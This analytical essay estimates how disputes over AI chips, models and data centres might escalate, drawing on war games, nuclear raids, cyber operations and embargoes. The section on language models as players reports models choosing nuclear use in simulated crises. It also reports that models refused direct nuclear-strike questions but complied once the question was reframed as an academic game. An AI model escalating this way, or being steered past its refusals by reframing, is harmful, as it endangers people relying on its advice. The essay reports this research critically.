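All these studies measure public opinion, which governments do not have to follow. The answers also do not translate into probabilities. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports a survey of 800 online respondents in which 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic measures, and 18 percent preferred offensive escalation. The last figure does not mean that a government would escalate 18 percent of the time, because a cabinet in which 18 percent of ministers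 wanted to attack would probably not attack at all.

Games with experienced players gave results similar to those of the surveys. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a series of American war games in which players were restrained in responding to cyber operations. The restraint could be peculiar to the United States, which is strong enough to absorb a large cyber attack without retaliating. It could also come from human psychology, if an invisible attack does not provoke the same gut reaction as a bomb. This second explanation would fit the jokes about the Predator, and it implies that people in other countries would also be restrained.

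Restraint can also come from confusion. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding and Dickson) describes three games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization, ran to see how American policymakers would respond to a deadly cyber attack at home. Players had no coherent framework for the problem. Harding (2026) told Congress that policymakers do not agree on what counts as an act of war in cyberspace, or as a proportional response. A firebreak that exists because nobody has decided what to do is less reliable than one that both sides understand, because a government might drop its restraint as soon as it settled on a policy.

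### Do threats stop cyber attacks?

A successful threat is hard to study because, when no attack follows, nobody knows whether the other side had planned one. Booth and Reddie (2026) address this problem in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* with a game called Tantalus. Players choose an action, then receive any threats from the other players, and may change their minds before acting. Their initial choices show what they would have done without the threats.

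In 394 games with 1,090 players, threats were as likely to stop a planned cyber attack as a conventional one. But players made far fewer threats when they faced possible cyber operations, apparently because they considered such operations inevitable. Threats of cyber retaliation were less persuasive than nuclear threats. The article gives no percentages, so a forecaster can use the direction of these results but not their size.

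Based on these findings, a state might well be able to deter cyber attacks on its own data centers by threatening to respond, but threatening to hack a rival's AI project would be one of the weaker threats it could use to stop that project. Both conclusions assume that the players cared about their imaginary countries roughly as leaders care about real ones, which Booth and Reddie acknowledge is the usual concern about war games.

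### Facing a rival with AI

*Algorithmic Stability* describes two games that CSIS ran in early 2023 to study whether a rival's use of AI makes a crisis more dangerous. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They represented Green State, a nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with Purple State, a nuclear rival.

The organizers randomly divided the players into two groups whose briefings differed in one detail. One group had an intelligence estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government. The other knew that Purple had such systems but not how it used them. The organizers scripted Purple to escalate in every round, whatever the players did.

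In the first round, a crisis without fighting, players picked three responses from a menu of 24. Players who knew Purple's capabilities and players who did not chose similar kinds of measures, and the average severity did not differ significantly. The groups may have differed in style, since 36 percent of the informed players' choices were of medium severity, compared with 60 percent of the uninformed players' choices. The uninformed players seemed to be testing what Purple could do.

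Purple launched a limited missile strike, then a much larger attack on radars, satellites, airfields and ports. After the larger attack, the uninformed players chose significantly harsher conventional retaliation than the informed players did. They reasoned that a strong blow would make up for what they didn't know and convince Purple to stop. Both groups rated the risk of nuclear escalation about the same.

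This result is weaker than it looks because it was the only statistically significant one of the six comparisons between the groups that CSIS reports. If AI knowledge had no effect, the chance of at least one false positive in six independent tests would be about 26 percent.

The five null results are weak evidence too. With about 15 players in each group, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 25 percent versus 75 percent. CSIS concludes that AI is not inherently escalatory, which may be true, but the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

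The players' discussions are perhaps more useful than the statistics. Some worried about attacking the data hubs that process information for Purple's armed forces. These hubs often share sites with energy and telecommunications infrastructure, so a strike might kill civilians and look like an attack on Purple's whole society. Players thought it could lead Purple to escalate further. The report is not quite consistent, because it also lists data processing among the targets that the informed players preferred. Still, years before anyone bombed a data center, experienced officials treated them as unusually sensitive targets without prompting.

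The treatment was also narrow, varying how much information players had about a rival that used AI for intelligence and planning. No player was told that the rival was about to gain a decisive and permanent lead, which is the fear behind sabotage deterrence. The games therefore cannot show whether a government would attack to prevent such a lead.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a war game with 580 players about cyber operations and nuclear weapons. Players who feared that their own nuclear systems could be hacked did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. Players who were too confident in their ability to hack the other side posed a greater danger, because their confidence encouraged them to attack its nuclear forces more aggressively. For a dispute over AI, this suggests watching for leaders who believe they can reliably disable a rival's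 systems, as well as leaders who fear those systems.

### Language models as players

Researchers can now run hundreds of turns of a crisis game without recruiting anyone, by having large language models play the leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises.

Payne adapted Kahn's ladder into 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose their actions at the same time. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more severe one to imitate accidents.

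| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic nuclear attack | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting its game against a copy of itself twice. The figures for all-out war therefore represent three cases. In two of them, simulated accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into all-out war, and in the third, Gemini chose it deliberately.

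In 329 turns, no model used any of the ladder's eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. When the models de-escalated, they only reduced the level of violence. Human leaders do make concessions, as Khrushchev did over Cuba, and many dangerous crises end that way, but none of the simulated ones did.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline and in all eight of its appearances in games with one. A gap this large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. The result is consistent with the idea that a dispute becomes more dangerous when leaders believe they are running out of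 time.

Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that put language models and national security experts through the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, very sensitive to the scenario's wording, and failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. A study by Rivera and colleagues from the same year also found that several models tended to escalate. Stronger models have appeared since then, but nuclear use in Payne's games was still far more common than in the historical record.

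Wording can even decide whether a model takes part. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the role of adviser to a state that was competing for a strategic resource and had the only nuclear weapons. Several refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. The main experiment changed only the language of the prompt and kept the first nine rounds identical, so any difference in the tenth must come from the language.

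If a forecaster had a model play out a dispute over chips a thousand times, the number of wars would mostly reflect the model's tendencies and the wording of the prompt, even though it would look precise. In Payne's games both sides made nuclear signals 95 percent of the time, far above any plausible rate for real disputes.

Models may be more useful as opponents for human players, because they can suggest moves that the players have overlooked. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent played China in a cyber campaign against a team representing the United States. After the American team protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed, the agent resumed its attacks on ports and also attacked the software companies that connect shippers, carriers and the military. A forecaster can use such a game to list ways a crisis might develop, then estimate the probability of each from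 other evidence.

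## The nearest precedents: raids on weapons programmes, cyber sabotage and embargoes

In war games, players often held back after attacks on machines and computer networks. Real cases are a better guide where there are enough of them. Three kinds of past action resemble what a government might do about a rival's AI: bombing a weapons programme, sabotaging it through computer networks, and cutting off its supplies. Sabotage deterrence relies on threats of the first two. A forecaster can build a small reference class from each, ranging from six raids to more than a hundred cyber operations.

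### Raids on nuclear programmes

Strategists distinguish two reasons for attacking first. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) calls an attack pre-emptive when the attacker believes its enemy is about to strike. A preventive attack responds to a slower threat, usually because the attacker expects the balance of power to shift against it and would rather fight sooner than later. RAND's example of a preventive attack is Israel's 1981 raid on Osiraq, a reactor Iraq was building near Baghdad.

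In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most were part of a war that had already begun. The table groups together repeated attacks in the same campaign and adds the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026.

| Attack | Part of an existing war? | Target's armed response within a year | Did war follow? |
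|---|---|---|---|
| Allies on a heavy-water plant in Norway, 1942–44 | Second World War | Fighting continued | Already under way |
| Iran on Osiraq, Iraq, 1980 | Iran–Iraq War | Fighting continued | Already under way |
| Israel on Osiraq, Iraq, 1981 | No | None | No |
| Iraq on the Bushehr power plant, Iran, from 1984 | Iran–Iraq War | Fighting continued | Already under way |
| United States on Iraqi nuclear sites, 1991 | Gulf War | Fighting continued | Already under way |
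| Iraq on the Dimona reactor, Israel, 1991 | Gulf War | None | Already under way |
| United States on an Iraqi enrichment plant, January 1993 | No | Occasional fire at patrol aircraft | No |
| United States and Britain on Iraqi weapons sites, December 1998 | No | Frequent fire at patrol aircraft | No |
| Israel on the al-Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | No | None | No |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | No | Missiles and drones within hours | Yes, for 12 days |
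| United States and Israel on Iran, February 2026 | No | Missiles and drones the same day | Yes, across the region |

The wartime attacks are weak evidence about escalation, because the two sides were already fighting. Two of the other six attacks led to war, an observed rate of 33 percent, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 70 percent.

Some of these cases are easy to miss. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* calls Donald Trump the first American president to attack another country's nuclear programme, which overlooks the American strikes on Iraq in 1991, 1993 and 1998. A forecaster who left out the 1993 and 1998 strikes would get a rate of two in four instead of two in six.

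They could reasonably be left out. American aircraft patrolled Iraqi airspace throughout the 1990s, so some exchange of fire was likely with or without a raid. The 2026 attack also fits badly, because it was much more than a raid on a nuclear programme. Its stated aims included destroying Iran's missiles and navy, and it killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. If the two attacks on Iran count as one conflict, the rate falls to one in five, with a plausible range of 4 to 62 percent.

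In all six attacks, the attacker was Israel or the United States, with British help in 1998, and the target was Iraq, Syria or Iran. Because the same few states recur, the six cases provide even less independent evidence than their small number suggests.

### Why some targets hit back

Israel had reason to expect that Iraq would not retaliate for the 1981 raid. Iraq had no ballistic missiles that could reach Israel, shared no border with it and was busy fighting Iran, as Yadlin and Siman-Tov (2018) note in *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria*. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann. Libya wanted to bomb Dimona in return, but Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest in helping.

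Syria in 2007 was more dangerous because it shared a border with Israel. Israeli planners tried to give the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, what Yadlin and Siman-Tov call "room for denial". If Israel did not claim the raid, Assad could pretend nothing important had happened. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, told President Bush he wanted total secrecy so that Assad would not feel forced to retaliate, according to PBS's *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007*.

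After Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, Syria first claimed to have driven off the Israeli aircraft, then said that they had hit a deserted military camp, and finally reserved the right to respond. Ten years later, the Israeli news site Ynet noted that no response had come. Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time of the bombing, told Ynet that the agency's analysts had expected an American strike on the reactor to start an all-out war. DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007* reports that the Israeli military had also prepared for retaliation.

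Hayden concluded that the analysts had been wrong, but they were predicting the response to an attack by American bombers, which would have been harder to explain away. Bush declined the mission partly because bombing a country without warning or public justification would cause "severe blowback".

Iran had no such way out in 2025. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) describes how Israel opened its campaign on 13 June by bombing the Natanz enrichment site, missile launchers and military leaders, and assassinating more than a dozen nuclear scientists. Iran fired back within hours. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 21 June, and Trump announced it on social media. Two days later Iran fired ballistic missiles at an American air base in Qatar, though Trump said it had given a warning first. A ceasefire followed that day.

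Unlike in the quiet cases, the attacks on Iran were larger and public, Iran had many long-range missiles, and it had already exchanged fire with Israel in 2024. There are too few cases to tell which difference mattered most, but Syria's restraint suggests that being able to retaliate does not by itself lead a state to retaliate.

### When one raid leads to another

Apart from how the target responds, a raid can lead to war if it fails to settle the dispute. The June 2025 strikes did not settle the one over Iran's nuclear programme. The Pentagon estimated that they had set the programme back by one to two years, Israel's atomic energy commission said many years, and the American Defense Intelligence Agency thought closer to a few months. Iran stopped cooperating with international inspectors, who could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about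 ten bombs after further enrichment.

Eight months later the United States and Israel attacked again. *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Trump accused Iran of trying to rebuild the programme but presented no evidence. The bigger war therefore began when the attackers returned, after Iran had signalled in Qatar that it wanted to stop.

Iraq's programme also suffered repeated attacks, over a longer period. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that the 1981 raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed any attempt to make it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein put more resources into the programme and hid it. American forces bombed parts of it in 1991, 1993 and 1998, but in 1991 they missed some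 sites because the United States did not know they existed.

The 2026 war also shows how far the consequences of a strike can spread. Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) records that Iran attacked Israel and American bases on the first day, 28 February. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, joined on 2 March and Yemen's Houthis on 28 March. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil tanker route, and its drones hit data centres in the Gulf. A ceasefire in April and an interim agreement in June stopped most of the fighting, but in July the United States struck 80 Iranian targets and Iran attacked 85 American military sites. In late October the Council on Foreign Relations still described the conflict as worsening.

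Both attacks on Iran came during negotiations. Israel struck in 2025 shortly before a sixth round of talks between Iran and the United States. The 2026 attack came two days after a third round that Omani mediators had called productive. A forecaster who lowered the estimated risk because the two sides were talking would have been wrong both times.

### Raids that governments considered and dropped

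Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, recorded both the attacks that governments carried out between 1941 and 2000 and those they seriously considered, because a list of attacks alone cannot show how often governments that consider attacking go ahead. An attack counted as seriously considered if, for example, a leader authorized a strike that never happened, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private.

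Fuhrmann describes 11 pairs of states in which one considered such an attack outside a war and did not carry it out:

- The United States against the Soviet Union (1950s), China (early 1960s), North Korea (1994) and Syria (2007).
- The Soviet Union against China (1969) and South Africa (1970s).
- India against Pakistan (1982, 1984 and 1986–87), and Pakistan against India (1984).
- Egypt against Israel (1967), Libya against Israel (1981), and South Korea against North Korea (1991).

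The six attacks in the table involved five pairs, if Britain's part in 1998 is counted with the American one. So five of the 16 pairs that reached serious discussion went on to an attack, or 31 percent, with a plausible range of 14 to 56 percent. The true rate is probably lower, because the attacks are well known while discussions that came to nothing may still be in closed archives.

India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. Kennedy's advisers discussed using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities, or sending Taiwanese saboteurs. In three of the 11 pairs, the target already had a nuclear arsenal: the Soviet Union in the 1950s, China in 1969 and Israel in 1981. None of the three would-be attackers went ahead. The only attack on a nuclear-armed state in Fuhrmann's account is Iraq's missile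 fire at Dimona in 1991, which missed.

These dropped plans create another selection effect. Suppose governments consider 20 raids, ten with a 10 percent chance of starting a war and ten with a 70 percent chance. If they carry out eight of the safer raids and one of the dangerous ones, about 17 percent of those raids would be expected to lead to war, compared with 40 percent if they had carried out all 20. Fuhrmann thinks war between India and Pakistan would have been possible, perhaps likely, if the Kahuta raid had gone ahead. A forecaster should therefore be wary of applying the record of actual raids to a target that past governments would have left alone.

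Scholars disagree about how much the fear of retaliation restrains attackers. A 2009 draft of Fuhrmann and Kreps's study reports that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation deterred states from attacking. Yet Fuhrmann's case histories include several governments that held back for those reasons. American officials thought the consequences of attacking China or North Korea would be too severe, and Indian officials feared condemnation. These findings may be compatible because the study looked at both attacks and serious consideration of them. Fear of the consequences might stop a government from ordering a raid without stopping it from discussing one.

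The war with Iran is a strong example of a government accepting the risk of retaliation. Years earlier, Fuhrmann had written that Iran might respond to an American attack by closing the Strait of Hormuz. The United States attacked anyway, and Iran closed the strait.

The statistical study is clearer about which programmes are at risk. States were much more likely to target a rival with which they had a history of violent conflict. The estimated effect is 2.845 (standard error 1.006). If this is a change in log odds, the usual scale for such models, a violent history multiplied the odds of being targeted by about 17, with a plausible range of about 2 to 120. Fox and colleagues reran the original code on the original data in 2020 and got the same estimate, which rules out a calculation error but does not test how well Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases.

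A cross-national analysis from the Rising Powers Initiative found that the risk of attack grew as a state got closer to a nuclear weapon, then dropped sharply once it had one, though nuclear states were still no safer than states that had never started a programme. Iran fits the first part of this pattern. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026), its leaders came to think that drawing attention to the programme could invite an attack, and Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew between 2023 and 2025.

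### Cyber operations between rival states

Governments have long sabotaged weapons programmes without bombing them. Reiter describes how Israeli agents blew up a French factory near Toulouse in 1979, damaging the reactor cores meant for Osiraq. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, physically damaged equipment at Iran's enrichment plant. Neither act drew an open military response, and aircraft later bombed both programmes.

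Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness set out to collect every cyber interaction between rival states from 2001 to 2011 in *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11* (2014), the best-known count of cyber operations. They expected these incidents to make relations more hostile because rivals already see each other as enemies, as they explained on the political science blog Duck of Minerva.

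They then checked how often cyber conflict spilled over into ordinary conflict. In *Cyber Spillover* (2014), Valeriano and Maness compared their 110 incidents with the Correlates of War Project's list of militarized disputes. Only three incidents had any connection to a dispute:

- Russian operations against Georgian websites came before the war of August 2008.
- An incident between China and Japan accompanied their displays of force in the East China Sea.
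- Syria defaced an American government website after the American ambassador visited a besieged Syrian city in 2011.

Georgia is the only case in which the cyber operation came before the war. Valeriano and Maness do not think the operation caused it, because Russia would have invaded anyway. One case in 110 is a rate of 0.9 percent, and the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 5 percent. If Georgia is excluded because the operation was part of the campaign, the observed rate is zero and the underlying rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent.

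These figures depend on what counts as a connection between a cyber incident and a militarized dispute. Rivals have such disputes fairly often, so some would follow a cyber incident by coincidence. If each pair had a 20 percent chance of a dispute in any given year, a dispute would follow about 22 of the 110 incidents within a year even if cyber operations had no effect. The count of three therefore reflects the coders' judgment that the incident and the dispute were about the same thing. It would leave out a response that a government publicly justified on other grounds.

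Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, writing for the Cato Institute, extended the period to 2000–2016 and found much the same restraint. They write, "Attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them." Of the 272 operations in their data, 148 were espionage, 89 temporarily disrupted a target, and only 35 degraded a target's systems. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* introduces a larger version of the dataset that the team released later.

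The 35 destructive operations are the closest matches for a forecast about sabotage. Even if none of them had drawn a military response, the true rate of such responses could plausibly be as high as 10 percent. Using all 272 operations would lower that upper limit to 1.4 percent, but most of the apparent precision would come from spying, which governments have tolerated for centuries.

There are at least three explanations for the small number of military responses, and they lead to different forecasts.

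The simplest explanation for the low rate of escalation after cyber operations is that they did little damage. In 2014 Valeriano and Maness knew of only one that had caused physical damage, Stuxnet. In *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (Perkovich and Levite, 2017), a collection of essays, Robert Schmidle, Michael Sulmeyer and Ben Buchanan wrote that "No one has ever been killed by a cyber capability". If that is the reason, the low rate would not apply to an operation that killed people or destroyed an expensive facility, because the record contains almost no such cases.

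Another explanation is secrecy, since a government may be able to hide an attack from its own public as well as being unsure who carried it out. The Syrian raid supports this idea even though it was not a cyber attack, because Syria lost an entire reactor and still did not retaliate. On this view, the risk of retaliation would increase if the attacker boasted or the victim's government publicly named the attacker. Secrecy would be hard to maintain if the target were a large commercial facility whose customers noticed the failure at once.

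Valeriano and Maness prefer a third explanation, that states deliberately restrain themselves. They argue that early uses of a technology often determine what later users find acceptable, as with the taboo on nuclear weapons after 1945. If they are right, the low rate could hold even for more damaging operations. But they also mention machine guns and tanks, which armies used widely from early on, so early use does not always lead to restraint.

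The firebreak in the survey experiments supports a version of this last view, but Stuxnet is still the main real-world test of how a government responds to serious physical damage from a cyber operation.

Governments may also choose cyber operations because they want to avoid a war, as the United States apparently did after losing a drone to Iran in 2019. If states mostly use cyber operations in confrontations they are trying to contain, the low rate of escalation is partly a result of the situations in which they use them. The same operation during a military build-up might look like preparation for an invasion, as it was in Georgia.

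### Embargoes and denial of technology

Sanctions sometimes replace force and sometimes precede it. The political scientists David Lektzian and Christopher Sprecher found that militarized disputes were several times as likely between two states after one had imposed sanctions on the other. This does not show that sanctions cause fighting. Governments seldom sanction their friends, so most of the pairs were already hostile. The sample also leaves out many cases in which sanctions might have worked best, because a target that gives in to the threat of sanctions is never sanctioned.

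The oil embargo on Japan is the case that most worries people. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and Britain and the Dutch government in exile took similar steps. Some historians think that Roosevelt meant to ration Japan's oil, and that officials turned the freeze into a complete embargo by enforcing it strictly. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, 134 days after the freeze.

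The embargo gave Japan's leaders a deadline. Japan had enough oil in storage to run its ships and aircraft for perhaps two years, and it grew weaker with each month it waited. It could seize more oil in the Dutch East Indies. The embargo therefore turned a dispute that might have lasted for years into a crisis in the ICB sense. But the embargo was a response to Japanese expansion, and Japan might have fought the United States later without it.

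Western controls on technology sales to the Soviet bloc lasted more than four decades without leading to war. The United States and its allies ran them from 1950 to 1994 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The controls covered arms, nuclear materials and goods with both civilian and military uses, including advanced computers and semiconductors. The Soviet Union spied, bought goods through front companies and copied Western designs, including IBM computers. The two superpowers came close to war over Berlin and Cuba, but they never fought over the controls before the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

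The two cases differ in several ways that could explain the outcomes. CoCom slowed the growth of Soviet power but did not disable the forces that the Soviet Union already had. The Soviet Union had plenty of oil, while Japan had almost none. No neighbour had a stock of advanced computers that Soviet troops could seize as easily as Japan could seize oil fields. Both sides also had nuclear weapons for nearly the whole period.

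Iran has responded to sanctions with both concessions and escalation. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, international sanctions helped shrink its economy by 20 percent between 2011 and 2015. Iranians elected a president who promised to get the sanctions lifted, and in 2015 the government accepted limits on its nuclear programme. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and imposed sanctions that cut Iran's oil exports by more than half. This time Iran began to exceed the nuclear limits. In 2019 the United States blamed it for attacks on six oil tankers, and Iran shot down an American drone.

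In August 2026, during the war, Trump announced new economic measures against any country that gave Iran a lifeline. According to Xinhua, Mohsen Rezaei, a senior Iranian official, said Iran would treat participation in them as an "act of war". Embargoes seldom work without the help of third countries, so they can spread a dispute to those countries.

A rough class of seven embargoes, including some that earlier sections mentioned, looks like this:

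| Embargo or cutoff | Force between the two sides within about a year? | War? |
|---|---|---|
| Oil to Japan, 1941 | Yes | Yes |
| CoCom controls on the Soviet bloc, from 1950 | None over the controls | No |
| Arab oil embargo on the United States, 1973–74 | No | No |
| American embargo on Nicaragua, 1985 | No open fighting | No |
| Russian arms supplies to Georgia, 1992 | Yes, Georgia seized an arms depot | No |
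| International sanctions on Iran, from 2006 | No open fighting | No |
| American sanctions on Iran, from 2018 | Yes, including the drone shootdown | No |

Force followed in three of seven cases (43 percent) and war in one (14 percent, with a plausible range of 3 to 51 percent). These rates are probably too high because the seven are well-known cases rather than a systematic sample, and most embargoes lead to little and so never become well known.

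CoCom is one case out of seven in the table, but the Soviet Union faced its controls for about 41 years. If such controls carried a constant yearly risk of war, 41 years without a war would be compatible with a risk as high as about 7 percent a year. By contrast, the risk after the oil cutoff was concentrated in a few months. Forecasters should therefore ask how fast an embargo weakens its target before deciding which case it resembles.

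### Comparing the three rates

| Reference class | Cases in which war followed | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raids on nuclear programmes outside a war | 2 of 6 | 33% | 10–70% |
| Cyber incidents between rivals, 2001–11 | 1 of 110 | 0.9% | 0.2–5% |
| Well-known embargoes | 1 of 7 | 14% | 3–51% |

The only clear difference is between cyber operations and raids. If they were equally likely to precede war, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about seven times in a thousand. The gap between raids and embargoes could easily be chance. The three ranges do not account for uncertainty about which cases belong in each class. For raids, the rate varies from 20 to 50 percent depending only on which cases are counted.

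The rates apply only after a government has acted, so a forecast also needs the chance that it will act. Embargoes and cyber operations are common, and raids are rare. Suppose a government has a 50 percent chance of hacking a rival's programme over some period and a 5 percent chance of bombing it. At the rates in the table, the possibility of hacking would add about half a percentage point to the risk of war and the possibility of bombing about 1.7 points, so most of the added risk would come from bombing even though it is less likely.

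A single dispute can also pass through all three classes. Iran faced international sanctions from 2006, Stuxnet by 2010, air strikes in 2025 and a regional war in 2026. In 2010, a forecaster would have been right to give a very low probability that sabotage would lead to war within a year, but the same probability would have been a poor forecast over sixteen years.

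## Disputes over chips, AI models and data centers so far

The longest-running dispute over AI is an embargo, and so far it has resembled the Western controls on the Soviet bloc much more than the oil cutoff of 1941. Since October 2022 governments have also quarrelled over the materials that go into chips, the copying of AI models and, in wartime, data centers. The diaries and memoirs that ICB coders rely on do not exist yet for these cases, so any coding done now rests on governments' public statements and actions.

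### American chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips, saying that China was using such technology to modernize its armed forces. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, then designed versions for the Chinese market that fell just below the limits, and a year later the department changed the limits to cover them.

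China replied in stages, first complaining to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products of Micron, an American memory-chip maker. From August 2023 it required exporters to have a licence to sell gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. When the US Commerce Department restricted another 140 companies in December 2024, China banned sales of both metals to the United States the next day. Each reply was the same kind of act as the one before it, which is consistent with the finding that states tend to mirror each other.

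China's leaders clearly perceived a threat. President Xi Jinping complained in March 2023 that Western countries led by the United States were trying to contain China. But the controls gave China no deadline for responding. Chips that Chinese companies already owned kept working, and the companies stockpiled more, bought weaker versions or smuggled the banned ones. China lost future growth in computing power, whereas Japan in 1941 could count the months until its oil ran out. The dispute therefore met only one of the ICB's three conditions, which is too few even for a near crisis.

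Washington was also willing to loosen the controls in exchange for money. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than earlier rules had allowed, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. He would hardly have offered these terms if he thought the sales would decide a struggle for national survival, though many in Congress thought the stakes were higher than he did.

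### Rare earths

China refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in products such as strong magnets. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven of them. Car factories soon ran short of magnets, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week in May. Talks in Geneva and London got supplies moving again.

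The dispute intensified again in the autumn, with chips more central than before. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its lists. On 9 October China announced controls that would cover goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. China would review applications case by case if they involved the most advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 percent from 1 November.

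Both governments now faced a threat and a deadline, but neither threatened force or seems to have expected any, so the episode counts as a near crisis. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and each suspended his government's newest measures for a year.

This dispute was probably easy to contain because either side could reverse its measure by signing an order, unlike damage from a bombing, and because both deadlines fell after a meeting the leaders had already planned. But the suspensions were due to expire in November 2026, so they only postponed the dispute. A forecaster should check what replaced them before treating it as settled.

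### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes cheap, simple chips for cars and appliances. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to take the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, saying that its knowledge and production might leave Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended its Chinese chief executive. On 4 October China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of the chips the company makes in Europe. Carmakers had only weeks of stock, and Honda cut production in North America.

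This was another near crisis, at least for the Netherlands, and it ended in the same round of bargaining as the rare-earth dispute. After the meeting in South Korea, China began to exempt chips for civilian use, and on 19 November the minister suspended the order. The Dutch and Chinese halves of the company kept fighting in court and over supplies, but by then the governments had largely stepped back.

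The Nexperia case shows how a host government can take control of a foreign-owned technology company without violence, and how quickly the owner's government may retaliate against a third party's factories. But Nexperia's chips do not train AI models, so the case counts as AI-related only because the definition covers chips in general. A forecaster interested in AI chips should leave it out.

### Distillation

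Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions, stores the answers, and adjusts the student until it gives similar ones. This is much cheaper than working out from scratch how to produce answers that good.

The developer of a teacher model has the most information for training a student model, because it can see the probabilities the teacher assigns to different answers. Suppose the teacher gives one answer a probability of 70 percent, a second 25 percent and a third 5 percent. A student trained on these numbers learns that the second answer was nearly right. An outsider who pays for access usually sees only the text of the first answer, and so needs many more examples. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, but they object when others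 distill their models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use the outputs to build competing models, though distillation is not illegal in itself.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). During talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

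If distillation is the main reason for the progress of American companies' rivals, the companies could slow those rivals considerably by detecting and blocking the accounts involved, and the US government has a strong motive to press them to do so. If it is only one of several reasons, the accusation is mostly a grievance. Either way, distillation resembles espionage, which governments usually tolerate, more than sabotage, because the owner of the teacher model still has it.

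The accusation gave neither side a deadline, and no one threatened force. The agencies issued a public advisory, and the companies can close accounts.

On 16 October China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, AI agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and technology that is already public would be exempt (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

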